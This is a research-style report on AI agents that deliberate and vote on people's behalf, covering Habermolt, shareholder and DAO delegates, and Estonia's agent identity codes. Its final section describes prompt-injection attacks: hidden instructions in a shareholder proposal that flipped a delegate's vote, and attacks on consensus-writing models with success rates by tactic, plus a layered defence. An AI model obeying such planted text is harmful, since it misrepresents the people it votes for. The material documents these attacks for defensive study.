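Claude's instructions suggest a way to combine the two methods. A delegate could ask its principal to make a few difficult choices, write down what it has learned from them, and let the principal correct the text. How well this works would depend on which model writes the text. Instructions written by GPT-5.4 gave an accuracy of 71%, no better than the ones people wrote themselves.

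## Habermolt: a public platform where agents deliberate for their users

Habermolt is a public website where agents act for people who can inspect and change the results. By contrast, Jarrett and colleagues built their stand-ins from existing data, and the people being imitated never saw what the stand-ins wrote. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt during a research fellowship in 2026. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Habermolt*, the site, including its lobsters, is designed to look like a joke. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports findings up to late May 2026, when 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations, or about 15 opinions per agent.

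### One user's path through the system

Ruth, an invented user with a 12-year-old son, creates an agent on the site, though she could also connect one that she runs herself. The agent she creates interviews her in a chat. Its instructions are to keep the conversation casual, ask one question at a time and save anything meaningful about her values. It saves these notes in a memory, a plain text document that it uses in every deliberation.

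One deliberation on the site was about whether to ban social media for people under 15. Low and Duys point out that the interview can shape a parent's answer. The same parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Suppose Ruth's agent asks about mental health and records that she is very worried.

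Ruth sets how often her agent looks for new deliberations. Each time, it reads the open ones and joins those where it judges that its memory holds enough to represent her. She may not know that it has joined. She can also send it to a particular deliberation, and it then interviews her about the topic first.

When the agent joins the social media deliberation, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences on Ruth's behalf. Its instructions require a clear claim in the first sentence and forbid hedging or presenting both sides. If the memory gives no clear signal, the agent is supposed to say that it has no clear position. For Ruth, it writes that the state should ban social media for under-15s to protect their mental health.

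Any agent can read all the opinions and propose a statement that the whole group might accept, whereas the Habermas Machine uses a central model for this. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the rankings.

Suppose 20 agents rank three statements. One statement would ban social media for under-15s, another would make companies switch off addictive feeds for them, and the last would leave the decision to parents. (The numbers are invented.)

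| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Ban | Feed rule | Parents decide |
| 7 | Feed rule | Parents decide | Ban |
| 5 | Parents decide | Ban | Feed rule |

The ban beats the feed rule by 13 to 7, the feed rule beats parental choice by 15 to 5, and parental choice beats the ban by 12 to 8. Every statement loses to one of the others, so pairwise majority voting produces no winner.

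The Schulze method also counts indirect wins, each as strong as the weakest majority in its chain. The ban beats the feed rule, which beats parental choice, and the weakest majority in that chain is 13. Parental choice beats the ban directly, but with a majority of only 12, so the ban ranks above it. The ban beats the feed rule directly with 13, while the feed rule beats the ban only indirectly, through parental choice, with a strength of 12. The ban therefore ranks above both other options and wins.

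The Borda count would have chosen the feed rule, with 22 points to the ban's 21. The Schulze method follows the majorities when they contain no cycle, so it is one of the rules that Kahng and colleagues proved can almost always give the wrong ranking when delegates mispredict what their principals want.

Deliberations have no rounds, and agents can join or propose statements at any time. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. Agents can move it up or down later, but Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, which suggests that agents rarely do.

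Once a week, Ruth gets an email about one thing her agent has done. A language model compares the agent's recent actions with the agent's memory and picks the action most likely to misrepresent her. The email links to a page where she can edit the text, ask the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it.

This check can't catch an error in the memory itself. Ruth might oppose a ban because she thinks parents should decide, but her agent's opinion matches its notes, so the email would probably be about something else.

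### Why the opinions sounded alike

Low and colleagues used the diversity of agents' opinions as an indirect sign of fidelity, because agents that fall back on the model prior should have similar opinions. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and is 1 when the representations point in the same direction.

Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 to other opinions in the same deliberation, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran themselves scored 0.747, even though these agents presumably used a wider range of models.

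Only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, while 766 were written from memory. Users also chose when to be interviewed, so they may have picked topics on which they had unusual views. Similar opinions are not necessarily wrong, since people who sign up for an AI research project may really agree about AI.

Opinions based on longer user profiles were, if anything, slightly more alike, with a correlation of 0.15 between the length of a user's profile and the similarity of their opinion to others. Low and colleagues note that people with long profiles may be a narrower group.

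A reanalysis of the *Twin-2K-500* digital twins suggests another reason. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) split each person's answer into the average answer to that question and the person's departure from that average. Using answers that some participants gave on two occasions, they estimated that about 61% of the variation in these departures was stable and the rest was noise.

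Most of the stable part, 55 of the 61 points, was specific to particular questions. For instance, someone may worry more than most people about social media but less than most about immigration. The twins recovered only about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. The twins did better on questions about which policies people support, but still recovered about a quarter.

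If Habermolt's agents work similarly, Ruth's agent would gain more from one question about age limits on social media than from more notes about her life. How the model uses its notes probably matters too. Ahn and colleagues gave a simple statistical model the same records the twins had, plus other people's answers to the target questions. It explained 15% of the variation in how people's answers differed from the average, compared with 5% for the twins.

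*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) studied the separate question of whether people feel well represented, with 746 US participants. An agent interviewed each person about an AI policy topic and then argued for them in a discussion about how to divide a budget. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. They rated their satisfaction at 6.9 out of 10, compared with 7.6 when they spoke for themselves among AI agents and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. But these agents had just asked about the topic, so the results are weak evidence of how well an agent represents someone when it writes their opinions months later from general notes.

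### Representative statements tend to be vague

Habermolt's winning statement is meant to be representative, so that the group recognises it as its own, and actionable, so that a policymaker could draft a policy from it. Low and colleagues compared the platform's process with nine other ways of producing a statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations.

Two language models judged the results. To assess representativeness, they compared each method's statement with one written from a single basic prompt and chose the one that better represented each agent's user. They also scored each statement's actionability from 1 to 5. A statement calling for AI to be transparent and accountable would score 2, while one requiring companies to publish documentation within 30 days of release, with yearly independent audits, would score 4.

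The table shows five of the ten methods. Each percentage is the share of comparisons a method won against the basic prompt, which scores 50% by definition.

| Method | Representative (GPT / Claude as judge) | Actionable (GPT / Claude as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's process | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, different counting method | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One prompt asking for a specific position | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
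| One basic prompt | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Central model writes statements, agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |

Habermolt's process produced the most representative statements, but they were mostly too vague to act on, even though the agents had instructions to propose specific statements and rank vague ones low. Low and colleagues explain that a statement acceptable to every agent has to stay close to what they already agree on. Once it names an institution or a deadline, some agents have a reason to reject it.

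The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the judge. With Claude judging, asking for a specific position nearly doubled actionability compared with Habermolt's process and lowered representativeness by only six points. With GPT judging, representativeness fell by 36 points. No users rated the statements, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

Vague statements were not necessarily representative, either. Seven of the ten methods, including the basic prompt, did worse on both measures than at least one of the first three in the table. Separating the writing from the ranking did not help, although Low and colleagues had worried that agents would write statements to win instead of to represent their users.

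Anthis and colleagues encountered a similar problem in 1,000 discussions among agents representing simulated people. The agents had to write a policy on swarms of AI agents, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The researchers then had agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, where more money for one meant less for the others. This forces agents to disagree openly, but it only suits decisions that can be framed as a budget.

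### Few users revise anything

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on Habermolt, only 8 had revised one. Some of the other 83 may never have read what their agents wrote, so the lack of revisions does not show that they were satisfied. Low and Duys initially treated revision as an afterthought but came to see it as the most important part of the design.

The few corrections show what kinds of mistakes agents make. Low and colleagues looked at 15 cases in which users told their agent what was wrong. About half came after a one-off email asking people to review risky-looking opinions. Some users toned down claims that were too strong, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Others wanted the opinion to acknowledge a second position besides the one the agent had chosen. Agents were told to avoid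 hedging and never present both sides, which probably contributed to both problems.

Asking the agent for a rewrite did not always work. One user objected to an argument for world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point about history but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up. Users saved nine rewrites, two of which they had also changed substantially by hand.

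### How a delegate drifts from its principal

No one has measured how quickly Habermolt's agents drift from their users. Low and Duys's published graph of proxy drift is an illustration based on synthetic data. But the way the platform works shows how a gap between agents and users can arise and grow.

An agent can misunderstand its user as early as the first interview. Ruth's agent recorded her worry about mental health but not her view that parents should decide. This omission would make little difference in a single deliberation, but the agent uses the same memory in every deliberation it joins, so each new opinion can repeat the mistake.

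A person's views can also change, though much of what looks like change is temporary. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time. In the larger of the two studies, they did so about 1% of the time or less in easy cases.

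The follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), had 404 participants and found rates of 6–20%. The researchers also trained a preference model for each person. The models were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable group, and they mostly became less accurate over time. Some people came to base their choices on fewer facts about the patients, which could reflect tiredness or a clearer view of what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which it was, and that people also need to give their reasons.

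Political views are unstable too. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) analysed a survey that asked Americans about 13 policy issues in January 2014 and again in late February. About 45% of the variation in answers was instability between the two rounds. The figure was 51% among people who knew less about politics and 38% among those who knew more. Lauderdale and colleagues expect even more instability on less prominent issues.

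Distinguishing lasting change from passing fluctuations takes at least three surveys of the same people. If changes last, a person's second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If people keep returning to a settled view, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a more elaborate version of this test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same people three times over four years. Settled views explained the answers better in 71% of their analyses, lasting change did in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

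Lasting change was rare and seemed to follow mainly from major public events. *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data*, which used the same survey, reports that lasting change was also somewhat more common among younger people.

So if Ruth gives a different answer about a familiar subject next month, she will probably return to her earlier view. An agent that rewrote its memory after every conversation would record each temporary change, and asking her on several occasions would give a better record. But the General Social Survey covers many subjects that people have had years to think about. When a question is new to someone, as Proposition 132 was to Kellee Morris, the Colorado voter, a delegate may need to drop the earlier answer at once.

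The gap can also change when someone replaces the language model, even if the person and the memory stay the same. The agents hosted on Habermolt all run on Gemini 3 Flash, so replacing it could change how they all interpret their notes. There is little direct evidence on this, but Anthis and colleagues tested a related question in 5,947 simulated budget discussions, randomly assigning each agent one of five models. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 brought the final budget closest to the preferences of the people they represented, and those on Mistral Large had the least influence. The differences were smaller among five Gemini models, so upgrading to a newer model from the same company might matter less than switching to another company's model. However, the study measured how much influence agents had, not whether a new model changed the views they expressed.

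Correcting one opinion can leave the same error in others. Suppose Ruth reads her weekly email, sees that an opinion is wrong and corrects it. Her agent will usually update its memory too, and future opinions will reflect the change. But if the agent has already joined 15 deliberations, about the average for the site, the same misreading may remain in the other 14, where the agent's opinions and rankings still count. Ruth would have to find and correct each one herself, which becomes more work the more her agent does for her.

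### Proposed remedies

Low and colleagues suggest replacing the plain text memory with separate notes, each linked to the opinions it influenced. If Ruth corrected the note about a social media ban, the platform could find every opinion based on it. They also propose asking users whether the agent got something wrong or they have changed their mind. If Ruth has changed her mind, her agent's past contributions may have been right when it submitted them, whereas a misreading was wrong from the start. They have not tested either idea.

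To get more people to check, they suggest prompts while users are already on the site, more frequent messages, and urgent alerts about opinions that are especially likely to be wrong. The review email is the only reminder they have tried. It prompted some corrections, but they had no comparison group and cannot say how many mistakes went uncorrected.

Other proposals would reduce the need for corrections. The interviews could be designed to find gaps and contradictions in the memory, and agents could learn to recognise when they are guessing. The current instructions already tell agents to admit when they have no clear position, but their opinions still came out alike. For vague statements, Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement to be more specific. They have not tested adding this step, and the group would probably need to vote again, because some members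 could object to the added details.

Low and Duys also want deliberations to matter enough that people come back to check what their agents said. Users would have more reason to check if the winning statement determined how their money was spent, but an unchecked opinion would then do more harm.

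## Shareholder meetings and online organizations

Shareholder meetings and decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) already hold votes that decide what happens to people's money. A DAO is an online body whose members vote, usually with tokens, on shared funds and rules. AI delegates are likely to cast binding votes in both settings before any government allows it, because votes are frequent, most members don't take part, and the rules let someone else vote in a member's place.

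A shareholder who doesn't attend a company's annual meeting can appoint a proxy to vote there. In a DAO, the vote-counting software accepts any vote signed with a member's cryptographic key, whether a person or a program signed it.

Most small shareholders don't vote. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) explains that one investor's stake is usually too small to justify the hours it takes to study the documents. The paradox of voting describes the same problem in political elections.

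People who invest through a mutual fund normally have no vote, because the fund owns the shares and its manager votes them. Since about 2021, some of the largest managers have offered pass-through voting, which lets investors direct how the fund votes their portion. At BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, investors choose a ready-made policy, such as one that favours environmental goals or follows religious guidelines. Each policy bundles many positions, as a party programme does.

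*Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that more than 900 funds offered pass-through voting in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier, and that more than 400,000 investors had enrolled. Take-up is still low where figures exist. In Vanguard's pilot, only 2% of eligible investors opted in.

### AI representatives for individual investors

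Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor in a fund a delegate that considers every proposal separately. The delegate would first ask about the investor's background and views, including open-ended questions that bring out their reasons. If the fund expected several climate proposals that year, the delegate would ask about climate policy in advance.

A language model would then estimate how likely the investor is to support each proposal. The fund could give one shared model a description of each investor, or fine-tune a model on investors' past answers. Fine-tuning may be more accurate, but a model trained only on environmental and social questions might predict badly on executive pay proposals.

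The fund would weight each delegate by its principal's share of the money invested. If investor i has put in sᵢ, the weight is vᵢ = sᵢ / Σs. The fund would estimate support for a proposal by multiplying each weight by the corresponding probability and adding the results. Here is an invented fund with three investors.

| Investor | Amount invested | Probability of support | Rounded to a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
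| A | $60,000 | 55% | For |
| B | $30,000 | 20% | Against |
| C | $10,000 | 90% | For |
| Weighted support | | 48% | 70% |

Fulay and colleagues leave open whether the fund should round the probabilities first, and whether it should split its shares in proportion to the support or cast them all with the majority. In this example, a fund that follows the majority would vote all its shares against the proposal if it used the unrounded probabilities, but for the proposal if it rounded them.

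Rounding is risky when delegates have little information about their principals. If the model's prior leans slightly towards yes, every such delegate might estimate a 51% chance that its principal would vote yes, and rounding would turn those estimates into unanimous approval. Unrounded probabilities avoid this, but they are harder for an investor to correct, because an estimate of 55% isn't clearly wrong whichever way the investor would have voted.

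The investor would get a notification explaining each decision, and could add context or correct a misreading. Few of Habermolt's users have made such corrections, and an investor with a few thousand dollars in a fund has little more reason to check than they do.

Enrolment is also a problem. If only 2% of investors will pick a policy from a menu, perhaps no more will sit through an interview. A fund could instead give everyone a delegate by default, but most of those delegates would have almost no information about their investors' views, so the model's prior would in effect determine how most of the shares were voted.

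Fulay and colleagues accept that delegates could make people less engaged, but they argue that small investors have little engagement to lose. A delegate might even increase it by pointing out the few proposals that matter most to its principal. They also note that the model may predict some groups less accurately than others. They compare the danger of many agents moving together to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading worsened a sudden fall in share prices.

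The proposal includes no experiment, but it suggests asking investors how they would vote on existing shareholder proposals, comparing their answers with the predictions, and then running pilots with asset managers. Its description of language-model representatives as "incorruptible" already looks too strong, because a delegate has to read material from companies and campaigners who want its vote. Andrew Hall, a political scientist, has tested a shareholder delegate.

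Luigi Zingales, Oliver Hart and Hélène Landemore have proposed a rival idea, "investor assemblies", in which about 150 randomly selected investors would discuss the moral trade-offs in company decisions and write guidelines for fund managers. Members of an assembly can change their minds after hearing each other, but almost everyone else in the fund has no say. Fulay and co-authors, including Landemore, see delegates as a complement to assemblies, but also hope that delegates could eventually predict how investors would vote with more time to study a proposal.

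### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

AI is already used in shareholder voting, but by asset managers. Fortune (2026) reported in January that JPMorgan Asset Management, which manages more than $7 trillion, had cut all ties with Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. These are the two biggest proxy advisers, firms that handle voting paperwork for investors and recommend how they should vote. JPMorgan would instead rely solely on an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ.

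The word "solely" overstates the software's role. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* quotes an internal memo saying that Proxy IQ collects and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. Portfolio managers use the results to guide their votes. Private Banker International adds that the platform produces recommendations for them. The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* says the company plans to use AI to "assist with voting", and notes that it had already stopped using the advisers' recommendations. The new step ended their help with managing the votes.

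Proxy IQ is therefore an adviser to a trustee. The manager decides what is good for the clients, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the platform asks clients what they want. If two people with opposite views on executive pay invested in the same JPMorgan fund, the manager would vote their shares the same way. Fulay's delegates would each try to move the fund's vote toward the view of the person they represent.

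A JPMorgan spokesperson told Banking Dive that the company would complete the switch in the first quarter of 2026. The January reports came out before most of the year's annual meetings, so they can't show how often managers have since followed Proxy IQ's recommendations.

US regulators have focused on the proxy advisers. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Department of Labor and the Federal Trade Commission to increase their oversight of these firms, naming ISS and Glass Lewis. In the order, he accused them of political motives, which shareholder advocacy groups dispute. Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees investment managers, called the advisers an oligopoly and urged managers to reconsider how they vote in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026), though he was not speaking for the SEC.

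Daly traced current practice to a 1988 letter from the Department of Labor, which said that pension managers must vote shares for the exclusive benefit of the plan's participants. It is unclear how a personal delegate would fit this duty. An investor may want to support a climate measure that lowers the fund's return, and a delegate would vote for it where a trustee might not. Fulay and colleagues describe the law on responsibility for AI proxy votes as uncertain. The pressure on proxy advisers gives managers a reason to build more systems like Proxy IQ, but it is still unsettled who is responsible when a delegate misrepresents its principal.

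### Delegates for DAO members

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal voting agents for DAOs in a February 2026 post. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Vitalik Buterin proposes personal LLMs to enhance Ethereum governance* (2026), his argument, like Hidalgo's, starts from people's limited attention. Each member would have an agent that infers their preferences from their writing and statements and votes for them. The agent would ask the member when it is unsure how they would vote and the matter is important.

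Suppose a DAO holds 300 votes a year. The agent is unsure about 60 of them, and 12 of those are important. If it asks its principal only about those 12, the principal gets about one question a month, which is far more manageable than voting every week. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* describes another post, in which Buterin observed that members who must decide something weekly take part eagerly for about a month and then lose interest.

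The arrangement works only if the agent can tell when it is guessing. An agent that had interviewed Kellee Morris, the Colorado voter, in the summer would have had no reason to doubt her support for the fentanyl measure, so it would not have checked with her. Telling agents to admit uncertainty did not seem to be enough on Habermolt.

Buterin also wants agents to judge confidential information, such as what a DAO pays a contractor, without revealing it to the people they represent. This could work through multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly calculate a result from data that none of them can read. A program could hide the number 7 by splitting it into 12, −9 and 4 and sending one part to each of three computers. If the program picks the parts at random, no part reveals anything on its own. To add up many hidden numbers, each computer adds the parts it holds, and the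 computers then combine their totals. Running a whole language model this way takes much longer than running it normally.

Even if the computation were perfectly secret, the votes would still be visible and could reveal confidential information. For example, a DAO of nine members might have to approve a contractor's secret fee. One member tells their delegate to vote yes only if the fee is below $100,000, the next sets the limit at $110,000, and so on up to $180,000. If the fee is $145,000, four delegates vote yes, and anyone who knows the limits can tell that the fee is between $140,000 and $150,000. Secrecy also prevents an honest principal from checking whether their delegate judged the matter as they would have, because they can't see the information it saw.

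Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* quotes Buterin's warning that "AI becomes the government" is dystopian. The abstract of Lane Rettig's July 2025 talk, *H-AI-L to the Chief* (Rettig, 2025), announces work on a similar idea for another blockchain, NEAR: an "AI President" that would govern it so that humans can focus on other things. A single AI president would require even less attention from members than personal agents would, but no member would have their own agent to correct.

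The NEAR Foundation has also planned to introduce AI delegates for members in stages. It says one part of the plan, House of Stake, is live. House of Stake lets people take part in governance by locking up NEAR tokens. There is no clear evidence that the AI delegates have launched.

### One delegate per person

Whether an organization needs to limit each person to one delegate depends on how it allocates votes. Companies allocate votes by shares and most DAOs by tokens, so a member with 60 tokens gains nothing by splitting them among ten delegates. But where each person has one vote, someone with ten delegates would get ten votes. In a discussion, the number of agents matters even if votes are allocated by shares or tokens, because one person with ten agents on a platform like Habermolt would look like ten people.

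The simplest check is a government identity number, but it lets the organizers see how everyone votes. Buterin favours zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. One common design works as follows:

- After an identity check, each member creates a secret number and adds a scrambled version of it to a public list.
- To vote, the delegate proves that it holds a secret matching some entry on the list, without showing which entry.
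- It also publishes a code calculated from the secret and the name of the vote. If the same member votes twice, the code is the same both times, and the system rejects the second vote.

The code changes with each vote, so nobody can use it to track a member's choices over time. The weak point is the identity check, because someone still has to establish that every entry on the list belongs to a different person, and the proof can't stop a member from selling their secret.

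### Coercion and vote-buying

A buyer will pay for a vote only if the seller can prove how they voted, and an employer can punish people only for votes it finds out about. Developers in the Ethereum community built MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure) to make such proof worthless. Members send encrypted votes that only a coordinator can read, and they can secretly change their voting key.

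Suppose a buyer pays Omar, a DAO member, to vote yes and watches him do it. If Omar has already replaced his key, the vote he casts with the old one won't count, but the buyer can't tell. The coordinator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that the count is correct. Members still have to trust the coordinator not to tell the buyer what Omar did. Estonia's online elections use a simpler version of this idea, in which people can vote again and only the last vote counts.

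Omar's delegate votes according to its memory, so the buyer could also pay him to add an instruction to that memory and get hundreds of votes for one payment. The buyer could ask to see the delegate's record of past votes too, a risk Grandi saw in his voting avatars.

This puts privacy in conflict with correction. Omar needs an accurate record to check his delegate, but if he can show that record to a vote buyer, it also proves how his vote was cast. The delegate could produce a false record on request, so that no record would prove anything, but Omar would then need a private way to identify the real one.

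*Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a speculative counter-proposal on an Ethereum research forum, avoids the conflict by having people vote for themselves, with MACI protecting their choices. Nobody has built it. Each participant would make seven decisions a day, which seems unlikely for members who already skip most votes.

### Proof of authority

When a delegate votes, the organization needs to know which member it represents, what it may do, and whether that member has withdrawn permission. Giving the delegate the member's cryptographic key is a crude way to authorize it, because a key that can vote may also be able to spend the member's tokens. Many token systems therefore let members assign voting power to another key without transferring their tokens.

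Estonia has a more detailed system for people who act on each other's behalf. Each digital mandate records who grants the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it ends, according to *Built for Delegation* by Ilves (2026), the country's former government chief information officer. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, and the owner can choose from more than 190 permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. If the owner instead lets an AI agent use his login, the tax office's system registers only the owner.

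In June 2026, the Government of Estonia announced "AI ID codes" to close this gap (*Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). An agent might have permission only to view data, or to make payments up to a certain amount. A similar mandate could let a delegate vote on a housing cooperative's repairs below €5,000 until the end of the year, and leave all other decisions to its principal.

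Estonia has since scaled back the plan. By September, the head of the state's project on AI agents was saying that agents would not receive personal identification codes and that people would remain responsible for what their agents did (ERR News, *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*). In October, ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* described a voluntary version, in which people can register an extra "agent code" for themselves and a central database shows which agent acts for whom. At first, only private individuals can register, with one agent each.

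Ilves argued that one person might run dozens of agents and would need a single identity linked to all of them. His version makes more sense for voting, because people will keep replacing their software and the organization only has to make sure that each person votes once.

Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, told the government that the bill was contradictory and dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registering agents achieves nothing unless they can also prove their identity as securely as a person can with an Estonian ID card and its PIN codes. The responsible minister, Liina Vahtras, replied that the technical work was under way and that changing the law first would do no harm if it failed. Her answer may be good enough for tax forms, where officials can reverse a mistake. Ansper's objection is stronger for votes, because an impostor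 who copied an agent's code could vote in someone's name, and a secret ballot would make that vote difficult to find and remove.

Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on November 12, leaving the decision to parliament (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Code for AI*). An agent code would show whose agent cast a vote, but not whether the agent voted as that person wanted. Meelis Kull, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Tartu, supports the codes but told ERR News that identifying an agent doesn't protect against mistakes, and that people must be able to revoke an agent's authority.

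No known public election allows software to choose and cast a person's vote. *Free to Choose* (Velmet, 2025) describes Estonia as the only country to use online voting in national elections, but Arizona State University's *Country Profile* reports that the country uses no AI systems in voting or core election administration. Some countries accept human proxies. In Britain, for example, a voter can appoint another registered voter to vote on their behalf.

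However, a ban on software delegates would be hard to enforce online. ERR News reports that one of Estonia's e-residents (foreigners with access to its digital services) has Claude deal with the tax office and manage his bank accounts, and only occasionally enters the security codes himself. If a voter let an agent choose a candidate and then entered the codes, the election system could not distinguish that voter from any other.

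## Attacks on delegates

A delegate with valid authority can still cast a vote its principal would reject, because other people write most of what it reads. Someone who wants to distort a result can change that material, tailor a proposal to the language models that many delegates use, or send several delegates for one person. Principals can also distort a result by telling their own delegates to exaggerate.

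### A shareholder delegate that changed its vote

Andrew Hall, a Stanford political scientist, founded Free Systems, a lab that studies AI and politics (profiled in Gilson (2026), *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*). In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, he describes writing down his views on corporate governance with Claude's help, including a preference for transparency and a distaste for proposals that put ideology before evidence. His delegate, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then read a shareholder proposal that Hall had chosen because it was politically charged. The proposal asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for the reasons Hall would have given.

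Hall then planted a message in the document, using characters that people can't see but a language model can read. In it, he invented support from large investors and proxy advisers, presented the proposal as a simple request for transparency, and told the delegate to vote yes. The delegate changed its recommendation to yes. Hall says recent models often notice hidden text and object to it, but it sometimes still fools them.

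In a second test, Hall gave Claude Sonnet 4 instructions based on the principles of the proxy adviser ISS and had it vote on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. Small changes to the instructions, such as stressing long-term shareholder value instead of accountability to stakeholders, noticeably changed the agreement rate. He appears to have adjusted the instructions using the same 35 proposals, so the agent might do worse on new ones. The agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often ISS voted each way. If ISS had opposed 28 of the 35, for example, an agent that always voted no would have agreed with it 80% of the time.

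Rewording a proposal swayed this agent less often than it swayed an agent without ISS's principles. But Hall did reverse the agent's vote on a proposal that it and ISS had both opposed, which asked Disney to publish a report on its diversity efforts. He added a section that told AI readers how to evaluate the proposal and claimed that major investors supported it. He concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real proposal.

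The two reversed votes in this one researcher's demonstration show that such attacks can work, but not how often. The models are also no longer the newest. Still, Hall is not a hacker, and he says he reversed his own delegate's vote in about ten minutes.

A simple program could delete invisible characters before a delegate reads a document, though it would have to keep those that languages such as Persian use in ordinary spelling. Visible falsehoods are harder to remove. Hall suggests telling delegates to judge a proposal by what it requires and ignore claims about who supports it. But endorsements are useful to people with little time, and Grandi's imagined voting avatar relied on them. A delegate could check each endorsement at its source, but it would have to read more material that someone else controls.

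### Attacks on a group statement

Gudiño-Rosero measured how often attacks succeed against language models that write a statement on behalf of a group. He used opinions that people in the UK had written in 2023 for the Habermas Machine experiments. For each of 62 yes-or-no policy questions, he took groups of three to six opinions and replaced one opinion in each group with an attack. The attacks argued for or against the policy and used five kinds of rhetoric. Some told the model to abandon its task, while others faked a finished answer and then gave the model a new task.

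Seven fairly small models wrote statements for the original groups and for the attacked ones. A classifier labelled each statement as in favour of the policy, against it or ambiguous, and an attack counted as a success if the label changed. Gudiño-Rosero kept only the cases where the original statement matched the group's majority opinion, which left 35,521 pairs of statements.

Attacks in favour of a policy turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing ones into supportive statements. Attacks against a policy turned 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of supportive ones into opposing statements. Statements from evenly divided groups were the easiest to manipulate, although these groups most need a fair summary.

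Direct orders to the model and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the models' main weakness is mistaking a participant's text for their operator's instructions, rather than being open to persuasion as people are. The ranking of these tactics is uncertain, though, because *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with three models, found that success varied widely within each kind of rhetoric.

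In nearly every model, attacks worked more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing parties that support independence from the UK. If delegates have a similar weakness, one campaign could gain more than its rival from the same attack.

These figures do not isolate the effect of prompt injection, because each attack replaced a real opinion. In a group split three to two, replacing one majority opinion with an ordinary opposing one would also reverse the majority. The figures also leave out many cases, because between 56% and 63% of the statements from three of the models failed to match the majority even without an attack. Some of those mismatches may be reasonable, since a statement meant to find common ground doesn't have to take the majority's side.

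### How far the defences helped

Gudiño-Rosero tested a three-layer defence on one of the models, LLaMA 3.1 8B. First, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) checks each opinion and deletes any that look like attacks. Next, other models reduce each remaining opinion to a position and a few reasons, so the model writing the statement never receives the participant's own words. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the writing model to list and count everyone's positions before it writes.

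| Defence | Statements whose position changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and summaries | 41.6% |
| Detector, summaries and a calculator for counting | 29.6% |
| Detector, summaries and training to count | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3% of the attacks and deleted no genuine opinions, yet the rate fell by only about ten points. Most of the remaining changes must therefore have another cause, probably the model's difficulty in following the majority of the opinions that were left. This would explain why counting helped so much. The full defence seems to correct an ordinary summarising error as well as block attacks.

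The defence also changed about 15% of the statements when there was no attack. In the earlier version of the study, Gudiño and colleagues found that these changes were concentrated in groups that leaned moderately against a policy, such as three people against and one in favour. More than half of those groups' statements changed. Summaries can also lose nuance or misstate what a participant meant.

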